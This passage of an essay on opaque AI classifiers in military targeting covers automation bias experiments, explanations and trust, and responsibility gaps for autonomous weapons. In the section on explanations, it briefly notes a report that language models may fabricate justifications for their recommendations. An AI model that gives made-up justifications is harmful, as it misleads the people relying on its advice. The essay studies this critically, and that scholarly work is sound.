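- the inputs, such as daylight photographs taken from a certain height;
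- the function, which is to pick out launchers and not to choose whom to attack;
- the possible outputs, which might be a mark on a screen or the release of a missile;
- the boundaries within which the army will use it, such as a particular stretch of road.

None of these requires anyone to interpret the classifier's weights. With this knowledge, the army could use the classifier only on a closed military road, where a larger share of the vehicles would be launchers and each flag would be more likely to be correct.

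Robbins applies the same reasoning to his military examples. He would let a machine of unknown reliability detonate roadside bombs, but only where nobody is close enough to be hurt. He thinks an armed sentry that seeks out and shoots people would be much easier to deploy where there are no civilians, "if that is indeed possible". He doubts that it is possible for many autonomous weapons, because they would meet an unlimited variety of situations. He concludes that it would be unethical to use a machine if a suitable envelope is too difficult to build.

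However, the conditions inside an envelope can change. A military road that is closed to civilians may fill with refugees within days if fighting cuts the other road. Somebody must keep checking that the envelope still holds, and must have the authority to switch the classifier off if it doesn't. Robbins also warns that an envelope may be unethical. An army could improve its classifier's record by driving every civilian out of a district, but the displaced families could fairly object to being forced out.

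Robbins is more doubtful about explanations. Suppose an algorithm puts a man on a terrorism watch list, and the explanation is that he is a Muslim who lives in a poor neighbourhood and likes *The Godfather*. An analyst can reject this only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. But if people know that, Robbins argues, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

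This dilemma is weaker than it seems, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list the good ones. An engineer who learns that a classifier relies on dirt roads to find launchers can see the problem at once, even though nobody can write down a rule that picks out launchers from 150,528 brightness values. Robbins acknowledges that an explanation may reveal relevant considerations that nobody had thought of.

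His other proposal is more useful to the officer. He suggests that explanations are needed for value judgements with morally serious consequences, and that people should not delegate these judgements to machines. By this standard, the classifier could identify a vehicle as a launcher, which is a question of fact, but the officer should decide whether to destroy it, given who is standing nearby. This division breaks down in practice if the officer approves every flag within seconds, because the classifier's output then in effect settles the moral question too.

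### Reliance and two kinds of trust

So far the officer has been asking whether to rely on the classifier. Armed forces usually ask whether their people *trust* AI, which may be a different question. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) note that traditional definitions of trust require goodwill as well as competence. Most also involve vulnerability, because trust requires the possibility of betrayal. Some writers conclude that nobody can trust an AI system, because it has no intentions towards anyone. Balis and O'Neill still use the word, but for them trust requires only positive expectations of the system's behaviour, whatever its motives, if it has any. That is close to what philosophers call reliance.

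The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied how ordinary people use words related to trust and found four dimensions, which fall into two groups. *Performance trust* concerns whether someone or something is reliable and capable, and *moral trust* concerns whether they are sincere and ethical. People mostly judge machines on performance and other people on both. Wood (2026) applies these results to weapons in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*.

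Wood describes a targeting system that dependably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons to them but takes no account of nearby civilians. A second system hits fewer targets because its designers built in safeguards that sometimes stop an attack. The first system earns more performance trust, and the second may earn more moral trust. Wood argues that it is a mistake to rank them on a single scale of trustworthiness. Trustworthiness also depends on the job, since a peacekeeping force might distrust a highly lethal drone that an army fighting another army would find satisfactory.

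The distinction is helpful, though the second system is probably not sincere or ethical in the way a person can be. Its restraint reflects what its designers cared about. Wood partly allows for this when he says that the safeguards may show the sincerity of the people who deploy the system. Balis and O'Neill likewise say that people often trust the provider as well as the software.

The distinction matters to the officer because failure and betrayal need different remedies. If the classifier flags a bus because of a dirt road, it has failed her, and more testing would help. If the manufacturer knew that the training photographs contained hardly any buses and kept quiet, it has betrayed her. That calls for contracts, inspections and penalties, and confidence in the software's average performance can't replace them.

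### Are people any less opaque?

A sceptic may feel that this caution is unfair to machines, because people's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable too. In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenters handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of these, they secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead. Participants detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they typically gave sincere explanations for a choice they had not made.

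John Zerilli and colleagues draw on evidence of this kind in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They suspect that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because human decisions seem more transparent than they are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their case to two premises to criticise it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.

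Three experiments support the suspicion. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found that people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms, although judges and recruiters seldom explain how they reach their decisions. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that the researchers think people wrongly believe they understand how others decide. But it may still be reasonable to demand more transparency from algorithms, even if most people do so for a bad reason.

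On the first premise, the machine is easier to investigate than the officer in one respect and harder in another. Engineers can rerun a classifier on altered photographs, but nobody can put the officer back into that morning with the same lack of sleep and a different road. However, investigators already know a great deal about how officers go wrong, because they are human too and know what it is like to be tired, frightened or in a hurry. Nobody has a similar feel for how a network comes to mistake a road for a launcher.

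The second premise is weaker. Some philosophers reply that when a technical detail makes a machine malfunction, people need an explanation in terms of its design. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A pilot might give the reason "The readings indicated a stall", and this was also true of the software. But to prevent a third crash, engineers needed to know that the software relied on a single sensor at a time. People who accept the double-standard argument often say that a machine's behaviour need only be explained with the everyday kind of reasons that humans give. Such reasons may be good enough while a system works, but they can leave out the fault that someone has to repair.

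An officer with an odd idea about dirt roads affects the strikes she approves. If a classifier has the same oddity, every unit using a copy of it will make the same mistake, perhaps on the same day. The number of copies alone could justify examining the classifier more closely than the officer, even if the two were equally opaque.

### What a person can do when asked for reasons

Another reply draws on a philosophical account of giving reasons. On this account, people who give a reason are often committing themselves to think and act in a certain way, rather than reporting something they have found in their own minds. Others can hold them to that commitment. If a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will tell her that she is being inconsistent, as well as revising their theory of how she makes decisions.

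Later experiments on swapped choices support this account. People who saw the same pair of faces again tended to choose the one they had been tricked into defending. In another study, researchers misled people about how they had rated a political statement. Many accepted the false rating as their own, and their attitudes were still changed a week later, especially if they had given reasons for the rating. The reasons people gave were therefore wrong about their original choices but consistent with what they went on to choose and believe.

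Suppose the officer says that she approved the strike because the vehicle was long and the enemy had fired missiles from the next field. A colleague can ask whether she would have approved it without the missiles. If she says no, and the following week approves a strike on a long vehicle with no launches nearby, he can object. He can also show her that the missiles came from somewhere else, and she can withdraw the reason and change how she judges the next flag. A program attached to the classifier could print the same explanation, and it might be accurate. But printing it does not change the classifier's weights, so the next long vehicle will get the same score as it would have without the explanation.

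The contrast is less sharp for language models, because a reason the model states becomes part of its input and can influence later answers in the same conversation. But the influence normally ends when that text is no longer in the input, and the model has no career or reputation at stake.

The reasons people give also have a serious limit. The officer's reasons are better evidence of what she will do next than of why she approved this strike. An inquiry that took her word for it could make the same mistake as the people with the swapped photographs, so it should compare her account with the logs and with her decisions on similar vehicles.

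She can still answer for relying on the classifier without knowing how its weights produced the flag. She might say that the army had tested this version on this road, that buses did not use the road, and that a second source had confirmed the flag. Another person can check each of these claims. If she can say only that the system flagged the vehicle, she has just described what was on her screen, and her commander can fairly ask why she believed it.

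## How do people behave when an opaque system advises them?

An officer who could give good reasons for relying on a classifier may not consider them when a flag appears on her screen. She may accept a wrong flag out of automation bias, or reject a correct one because it came from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Experimenters usually test for both by asking people to judge a case alone, then showing them advice and counting how many change their answers.

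### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, responded to advice on a military task. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then offered an answer, and the person could keep or change their own. The experimenters randomly varied whether they called the adviser an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as thoroughly tested or still in training, and whether its answer was right.

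People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. But few participants were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

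The main weakness is that switching is not a mistake if the advice is good. In practice, participants identified only 53 per cent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so many had little reason to stick to their first answer.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, all civilians aged 25 or under with some university education. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent.

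These percentages appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, about half of which had correct advice. For rounds with wrong advice only, the adjusted estimates are about twice as high, at 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. In some of those rounds, participants had already chosen the wrong answer, so the advice could not mislead them. If participants began as accurately as they had during practice (77 per cent for cadets, 52 per cent for civilians), wrong advice led roughly one in ten cadets and one in three civilians who started with the correct answer to abandon it.

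The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably much too high. The cadets should have received correct advice in about 258 of their 516 rounds, and the experimenters counted 229 rejections. A rejection rate of nearly nine in ten is hard to believe. In most of these rounds, the cadets had presumably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

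The experiment is therefore decent evidence that these cadets were harder to mislead, but weak evidence about algorithm aversion. It also does not establish why the cadets did better. The difference remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, and the study did not randomly assign people to military training.

### Simulated drone strikes

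*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much worse results in a harder task. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had warned participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible. The robot contradicted the participant in a randomly chosen half of the trials.

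In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their answer in 58 per cent of the cases where a robot contradicted them, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In an online version with 423 people, they reversed it in 67 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed their answer in 68 per cent of cases when a talking humanoid contradicted them, and in 65 per cent when a plain machine did so by displaying its verdict in a text box.

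Participants never learned whether an answer was right, so they could not discover that the advice was worthless. The online group rated the robots as more capable at the task than themselves. Changing their minds would have been sensible if that had been true, but they were wrong to credit an untested machine with skill. Remembering a symbol that appeared for less than a second is quite different from interpreting a drone image, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to military procedure.

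*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment with almost the opposite result. The researchers showed 81 Australian trainee officers film clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers carrying a weapon or a harmless object such as a phone or camera. The trainees controlled a simulated gun and had orders to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those that recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the trainees' decisions, though with only 81 participants, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

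The two results are compatible. Dobos and colleagues suggest that their trainees were confident in what they could see for themselves. In the first drone experiment, people who reversed their answers had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who held firm. Advice seems to have most influence when people have least evidence of their own. If so, the officer may well overrule the classifier when she has a sharp picture of a bus, but she is more likely to accept its flag when the picture is grainy. That is reasonable if the classifier is more accurate than she is on grainy pictures, but if it is just as inaccurate, she defers to it when her check is most needed.

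### Advice to serving personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) studies conditions closer to real targeting. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a detailed replica of a military decision-support system and, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when the expected harm to civilians was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

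The researchers call this algorithm aversion and report no evidence of automation bias. Their result counts against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But approving fewer strikes is an error only if the rejected strikes were justified, and comparing a machine with a human source does not show how often people accept wrong advice from either. More detail made participants as willing to act on the software's information as on an officer's, which is an improvement only if the software was as reliable as the officer. Shereshevsky himself stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

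People might treat a machine's advice differently after working with it for a long time. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with an assistant, a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. They then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war by choosing one of five options. Their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, and they chose again. About half changed their choice, 20 of 41 with the robot and 10 of 21 with the human. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of these 30 cadets changed again.

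The robot's influence looks very similar to the human's, but the groups were small. No group reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. Still, it is concerning how quickly they followed two opposite recommendations. Robbins's proposal to leave value judgements to people gives little protection if those people base their values on the latest advice they received.

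Researchers have mostly asked more senior officers what they would trust, which may differ from what they would do. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about an imaginary AI system for high-level decisions, varying its features. The officers expressed more trust in precise systems with non-lethal uses, some human control and international oversight.

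### When explanations make things worse

An explanation might help the officer notice a wrong flag, or it might just make the classifier look competent. In 2021 the computer scientist Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this on online workers who had no special expertise and little at stake, using an AI about as accurate as the workers. The workers judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw an explanation. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

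*AI for Military Decision Making*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that language models may fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept mistaken recommendations. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in a 2025 experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model's response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Enemy positions are harder to look up than the answers to factual questions, so sources might help an intelligence analyst less, particularly if they are secret reports she cannot open.

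### When explanations reduce over-reliance

In five experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), a total of 731 people had to find the correct exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check. They helped little when the maze was easy, since people could already check the answer themselves, or when the explanation took as much effort as the maze. Larger rewards for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it.

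Explanations work unusually well for mazes. If the software draws its route, a person can check whether the line runs through a wall much faster than they could find a route themselves. A heatmap over the wheels of a bus can't be checked this way, because the wheels look the same whether the classifier is right or wrong. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have argued that explanations of AI advice improve people's decisions only when they help people verify the advice, and that most explanations do not. A link to a second photograph taken from the side might help the officer more than an accurate account of the classifier's weights.

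Designers can also try to make people think before they see the advice. In a 2021 study, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing ingredients. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But people liked the most effective designs least, so a staff under pressure might switch them off.

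Committing to an answer first does not by itself stop people from deferring to the system. Participants in the drone experiments always did so, and most still changed their answers when the robot contradicted them. A forced pause may help people who still have evidence to examine, but these participants could not re-examine a symbol that had already vanished from the screen.

Expertise helps people resist wrong advice, though less than one might hope. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists full breast X-rays, along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the supplied rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got only about 20 per cent right and the most experienced about 45 per cent.

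Knowing a subject is also different from knowing how AI fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of this research by Romeo and Conti, who found that designs work best when they prompt people to question advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

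The best pooled evidence casts doubt on a reason armies often give for keeping a human in the loop, which is that the person and the machine will correct each other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), whom Lushenko cites, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed more promise. Pairs tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. Explanations made no significant difference overall.

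A simple case shows how a pair can do worse than its stronger member. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 900 right, while an officer working alone would get 800 right. She reviews all its labels and overrules 100 of them:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer accepts | 840 | 60 |
| Officer overrules | 60 | 40 |

The pair gets 880 right, because she corrects 40 of the classifier's errors but introduces 60 new ones. That is better than she would do alone but worse than the classifier would. To beat the classifier, she must correct more errors than she introduces, so she needs some way of telling when it is likely to be wrong. Telling her to be more sceptical in general would make her overrule more correct labels as well as more incorrect ones.

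This arithmetic is not enough reason for the army to remove the officer, because it gives equal weight to a missed launcher and a destroyed bus, which are not equally serious errors. If most of the 60 new errors are launchers she spared and most of the 40 corrections are buses, the officer and classifier together may be preferable to the classifier alone, even though they are less accurate. The pooled experiments also date from before mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. A stronger classifier would make fewer errors, which would leave the officer fewer to correct and make her more likely to be wrong each time she overruled it.

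### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Advisory systems in laboratory experiments are wrong far more often than any system an army would knowingly buy, because experimenters need errors to study. In the aircraft test, half the advice was wrong. If only 3 flags in 100 were wrong, as in the officer's field record, about three-quarters of the participants in a ten-round test would see no errors (0.97<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.74). The officer may go weeks without noticing one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Short experiments with error-prone systems may therefore underestimate how readily the officer will accept the rare wrong flag.

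The pace of work is another difference. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how an American corps used the Maven Smart System, software that speeds up targeting, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. On those figures, each person covers about a hundred times as much work. The aircraft test had a time limit but lasted only minutes, so it did not show how an officer would judge flags after ten hours on duty with forty more waiting. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. That seems right for an officer in that position, but their argument is philosophical and they did not measure how quickly judgement runs out.

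An experiment on one person at a screen also leaves out the safeguards of a headquarters, where an officer may have colleagues, a lawyer and other intelligence, and knows that real people will die if she is wrong. Such an experiment cannot test how the organisation can make matters worse, either. Kahn and colleagues note that if commanders write standing procedures instructing staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those commanders and not with an operator's psychology. Balis and O'Neill regard organisational trust as the hardest kind to get right.

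Experiments are much better at showing what pushes people towards or away from a machine's advice than at predicting how often an officer will accept a wrong flag. An army could measure that in its own exercises by inserting wrong flags at a realistic rate, late in a long shift, and counting how many its officers approve with and without an explanation on the screen. Airport security services already do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags and records whether the screener spots them.

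## Does opacity make it impossible to hold anyone morally responsible?

Suppose the officer accepts the classifier's wrong flag and orders the strike, killing the passengers on the bus. She did not know the vehicle was a bus, and no engineer could have told her that this photograph would score 0.93. According to one well-known argument, there may be nobody to blame for deaths like these, however thorough the inquiry.

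Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. If someone burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way, it is his own fault. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to do that. Operating manuals divide responsibility in the same way. An operator who knows what a machine will do can control it, and she accepts responsibility for the results by switching it on. Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement because nobody can list in advance what they will do. Matthias imagines a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower, and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour while he misses an important meeting. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer, which could not have predicted or prevented this.

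Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an uncrewed aircraft, directed by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. He considers the designers, the commander and the machine in turn, and rules out all three. Combined, the two arguments run as follows:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if she had control over it and could have foreseen it.
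2. Nobody controls or can foresee the particular outputs of a system that learns.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
4. So if such an output causes harm, nobody is to blame.

Sparrow adds that an army fights justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

Only Matthias relies on opacity. He describes neural networks as black boxes whose behaviour is the only evidence of what information they store. Sparrow thinks an officer may still be responsible for using a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He compares it to artillery, where the officer who orders fire accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place. He sees a responsibility gap only when a machine really chooses its own targets. A classifier that multiplies numbers is far from that, so his argument does not directly apply to the bus, though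 he sees a related problem when a pilot must rely on an AI system to tell friend from foe.

The third premise is the least controversial, and much more secure than the first two. Sparrow argues that punishment requires someone who can suffer, and that a machine capable of real suffering would be a moral person, so sending it to war would save nobody from harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) leaves open whether machines might one day meet the conditions for responsibility, but agrees that it would be absurd to hold today's machines responsible.

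### What the officer could foresee

In a footnote, Matthias considers the reply that engineers can predict how a learning system will perform on average. He says that even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, errors can still occur, so such a prediction does not help to settle who is responsible.

But people can be to blame for harm even if they weren't certain it would happen and didn't know who would suffer it. A man who fires a rifle across a busy road is to blame if he hits someone, even though he couldn't have said whom he would hit. The officer's classifier is correct for 97 of every 100 vehicles it flags. If she approves 200 strikes and the errors are independent, she should expect about six mistakes. The chance of none is about 1 in 440, so she can be almost certain that she will hit the wrong vehicle at some point.

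That is not yet a reason to blame her, since a surgeon who performs 200 difficult operations can also be nearly certain that at least one patient will die. It matters more whether the officer knows enough about the errors to guard against them. If she knows only that three flags in a hundred are wrong, she can take general precautions, such as asking for a second source or holding fire near villages. If she knows that the system wrongly flags buses on dirt roads, she can look for a row of windows. Foreseeing the type of error is therefore enough for blame if that knowledge points to a reasonable precaution and she doesn't take it. Opacity tends to keep people's knowledge general, which excuses some mistakes but not a failure to take the precautions that general knowledge allows.

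### Control over a risk

In the bus case, the officer lacked knowledge but had complete control over the strike, because it would not have happened if she had refused. The claim that nobody has control is more plausible for autonomous weapons, which attack without a person approving each strike.

Johannes Himmelreich, one of several philosophers who deny that autonomous weapons create responsibility gaps, argues that a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she could give such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. If she sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region and attack launchers, she does not control whether it hits a particular bus, because in many similar situations the same order would lead it to hit something else, or nothing. But she controls whether people in the region face the risk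 of a mistaken attack by this weapon, since without her order they would not.

The passengers' families are likely to feel that she is responsible for the deaths and not just for a risk. This leaves three claims that cannot all be true: she did not control the deaths, responsibility requires control, and she is responsible for the deaths. One way to resolve the conflict is to drop the third claim. If two commanders send identical weapons over similar roads with equal care, they have behaved equally well or badly, even if only one of the weapons hits a bus. We can judge both commanders by the risk they imposed and still expect the one whose weapon hit the bus to answer to the families. But her control over the risk does not show that she was wrong to impose it. To judge that, we also need to know what she had done to reduce it.

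### Choosing to act in ignorance

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own but do not fully understand what they are doing. He thinks commanders do not control child soldiers, so nobody is responsible when the children kill civilians. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, find this implausible. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, and Simpson and Müller hold its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult accomplices responsible for the children's killings. It is negligent to give people tools for a task they are not competent to perform, so an adult who gives a learner the car keys and stays at home cannot excuse herself by saying that she wasn't driving.

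A drunk driver may be unable to see the pedestrian in front of him, but he is to blame for having driven in that state. People can likewise be responsible for harm caused by an opaque system because they chose to use it. If an army deploys a classifier without finding out how it performs on local roads, the army is responsible for its own ignorance, and that ignorance does not excuse the resulting deaths.

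This reasoning works only if the earlier choice was wrong. If the army tested the classifier carefully and had good reason to expect fewer mistakes with it than without it, the choice to use it was not wrong and can't be grounds for blame later. The person we want to blame must also have made the earlier choice. A lieutenant who arrived last week and read in the manual that the classifier had passed its tests did not make the choice that led to the ignorance.

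Matthias argues that society often has no acceptable alternative to learning machines, because fixed programs cannot do the work. If so, people may not be to blame for a risk they could not reasonably avoid. The argument is more convincing for his example of a cancer-detection program for rural areas with no experienced pathologist than for an air strike. The officer can refuse to approve a strike, although the launcher may then fire on a city.

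### A readable system that is too fast

A responsibility gap could also arise without opacity. Suppose a ship's defensive gun follows one readable rule: fire at anything that approaches faster than 250 metres a second and does not send the friendly signal. A friendly pilot with a broken transmitter dives towards the ship, and the gun shoots him down. Nobody knew that his transmitter would fail, and the gun reacted in a fifth of a second, too fast for anyone to stop it.

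Matthias lists speed as a separate reason why people cannot supervise some machines. If a lack of control at the crucial moment were enough to remove responsibility, the gun with a readable rule would create a responsibility gap just as the network does. But investigators would ask who wrote the rule and whether they had thought about broken transmitters. The advantage of a readable rule is that people can ask these questions before anyone dies.

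But an opaque system does not always create a responsibility gap. Suppose the army uses the classifier only on a closed military road, where engineers have tested it on thousands of vehicles and an observer checks every vehicle it flags. If the observer reports a bus and a general orders the strike anyway, the general cannot use the network's opacity as an excuse. Miller similarly argues that the unpredictability of self-learning weapons does not necessarily rule out using them under some restricted conditions.

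### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Even careful people will sometimes kill the wrong person. Simpson and Müller deal with these deaths using a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability a system is required to have. In their bridge example, the builder is to blame if the bridge collapses because there was too much sand in the concrete, and a driver is to blame if it collapses because he took a seven-ton lorry over it despite a five-ton limit. But engineers may reasonably decline to build for a flood expected once in 300 years, because the money would do more good elsewhere. If such a flood destroys the bridge, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

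With some products, one failure is not enough to show whether the product meets the required standard. If the standard allows 1 in 1,000 people who take the malaria drug mefloquine to suffer hallucinations, for example, we cannot tell from one man's hallucinations whether the drug meets it. The company that sells the drug is still responsible for his suffering and may owe him compensation, but it may not be to blame, because the drug does more good than harm. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could likewise leave a "blameworthiness gap", in which civilians die and nobody deserves blame.

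They set two conditions for this. The weapons must put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. Suppose human crews would wrongly destroy ten civilian vehicles in every thousand strikes, the army's classifier would destroy six, and a better one available to the army would destroy four. The army's classifier meets the first condition but not the second. If the army used the better one, the four remaining mistakes would be tragic but might be blameless.

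But an army needs trustworthy figures to claim this excuse, and opacity makes them harder to get. A test result may not hold on another road or against an enemy who has learned to hide. The army also needs an honest estimate of how often its human crews make mistakes. The civilians at risk have not agreed to any tolerance level. Simpson and Müller conclude that public authorities have a duty to test and license these weapons, and are themselves to blame when a failure to regulate them leads to deaths.

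Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp take a similar view. They argue that there is no responsibility gap, because a harm is either blameless or the fault of someone further back, such as a developer or a regulator. They worry more about what they call control gaps, in which a machine is less safe than morality requires. On their view, an inquiry should ask whether this classifier was safe enough to use on that road, even if nobody is to blame.

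### A challenge to the pessimists

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when such a gap occurs. On his definition, there is a gap only if a machine's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible for what it did. But autonomy does not excuse carelessness or malice. If an engineer sends out a driverless vehicle without trying to identify or reduce the risks, she is to blame when it injures bystanders, however unpredictable it was. Believers therefore need an example of conduct that would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine caused the harm, but is blameless because the machine was autonomous, and Königs does not think they have given one.

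Perhaps the best reply is that automation removes a person who could have been at fault. If a human analyst glanced at the photograph and carelessly called the bus a launcher, she would be to blame. When a classifier makes the same mistake, there is no careless analyst to blame. Himmelreich uses this comparison to define a gap, which exists when nobody is responsible for what the machine did but a human who had done the same thing would have been. Königs objects that this depends on which human we imagine, since a careful analyst might have made the same mistake blamelessly. He is right, but some analysts are careless, and replacing them leaves some families with nobody to blame where they would once have had somebody. Those families are worse off in that respect, though there will be fewer such families if the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

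Königs also doubts that gaps would matter much if they existed. Some people fear that without the threat of blame, armies and manufacturers would stop taking care. Königs replies that careless people would still be to blame, so they would still have a reason to be careful. Sparrow objects that if nobody is responsible for killing our enemies, we fail to respect them and treat them "like vermin". Königs thinks that saving even one life matters more than expressing respect, and that a government could express it in other ways, such as monuments or a minute's silence. This does not answer Sparrow's further claim that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, since they would not learn this from a monument.

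The philosopher John Danaher suggests that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet, as when an officer must either risk hitting a bus or let a launcher fire on a city. People who make such choices may carry the burden for the rest of their lives. Delegating these choices to a machine could spare them that burden, but only if we accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

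Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, regards that burden as a safeguard because guilt and hesitation restrain violence. Filler warns that AI can become "a kind of moral car wash" for leaders who want to feel that a killing was technically authorised and not their own doing. Danaher's suggestion is more attractive for allocating scarce hospital beds, where somebody must go without whatever is decided. In war, an officer's discomfort may make her look at the photograph again.

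### Taking responsibility voluntarily

Some philosophers propose that people close the gap by volunteering to take responsibility. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard describe a "moral gambit", in which the people who design or deploy an autonomous weapon accept responsibility in advance for everything it may do, including what nobody can predict. They must accept it freely and with full knowledge of the risks, not simply because of their rank. Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because a volunteer's willingness to take the blame does not make it acceptable to gamble with other people's lives.

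It is also doubtful whether people can become blameworthy by agreeing to take the blame. A man who offers to take the blame for his brother's burglary is still not to blame for it. Maximilian Kiener argues that people can instead make themselves *answerable* for harm caused by AI, even after it has happened. A colonel who declared that she would answer for the bus strike would owe the families an explanation and perhaps an apology, though she had done nothing wrong. This seems most useful when nobody is at fault. But an army could present a willing colonel to the public and close the inquiry before anyone asks the manufacturer for its test results.

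### Too many people to blame

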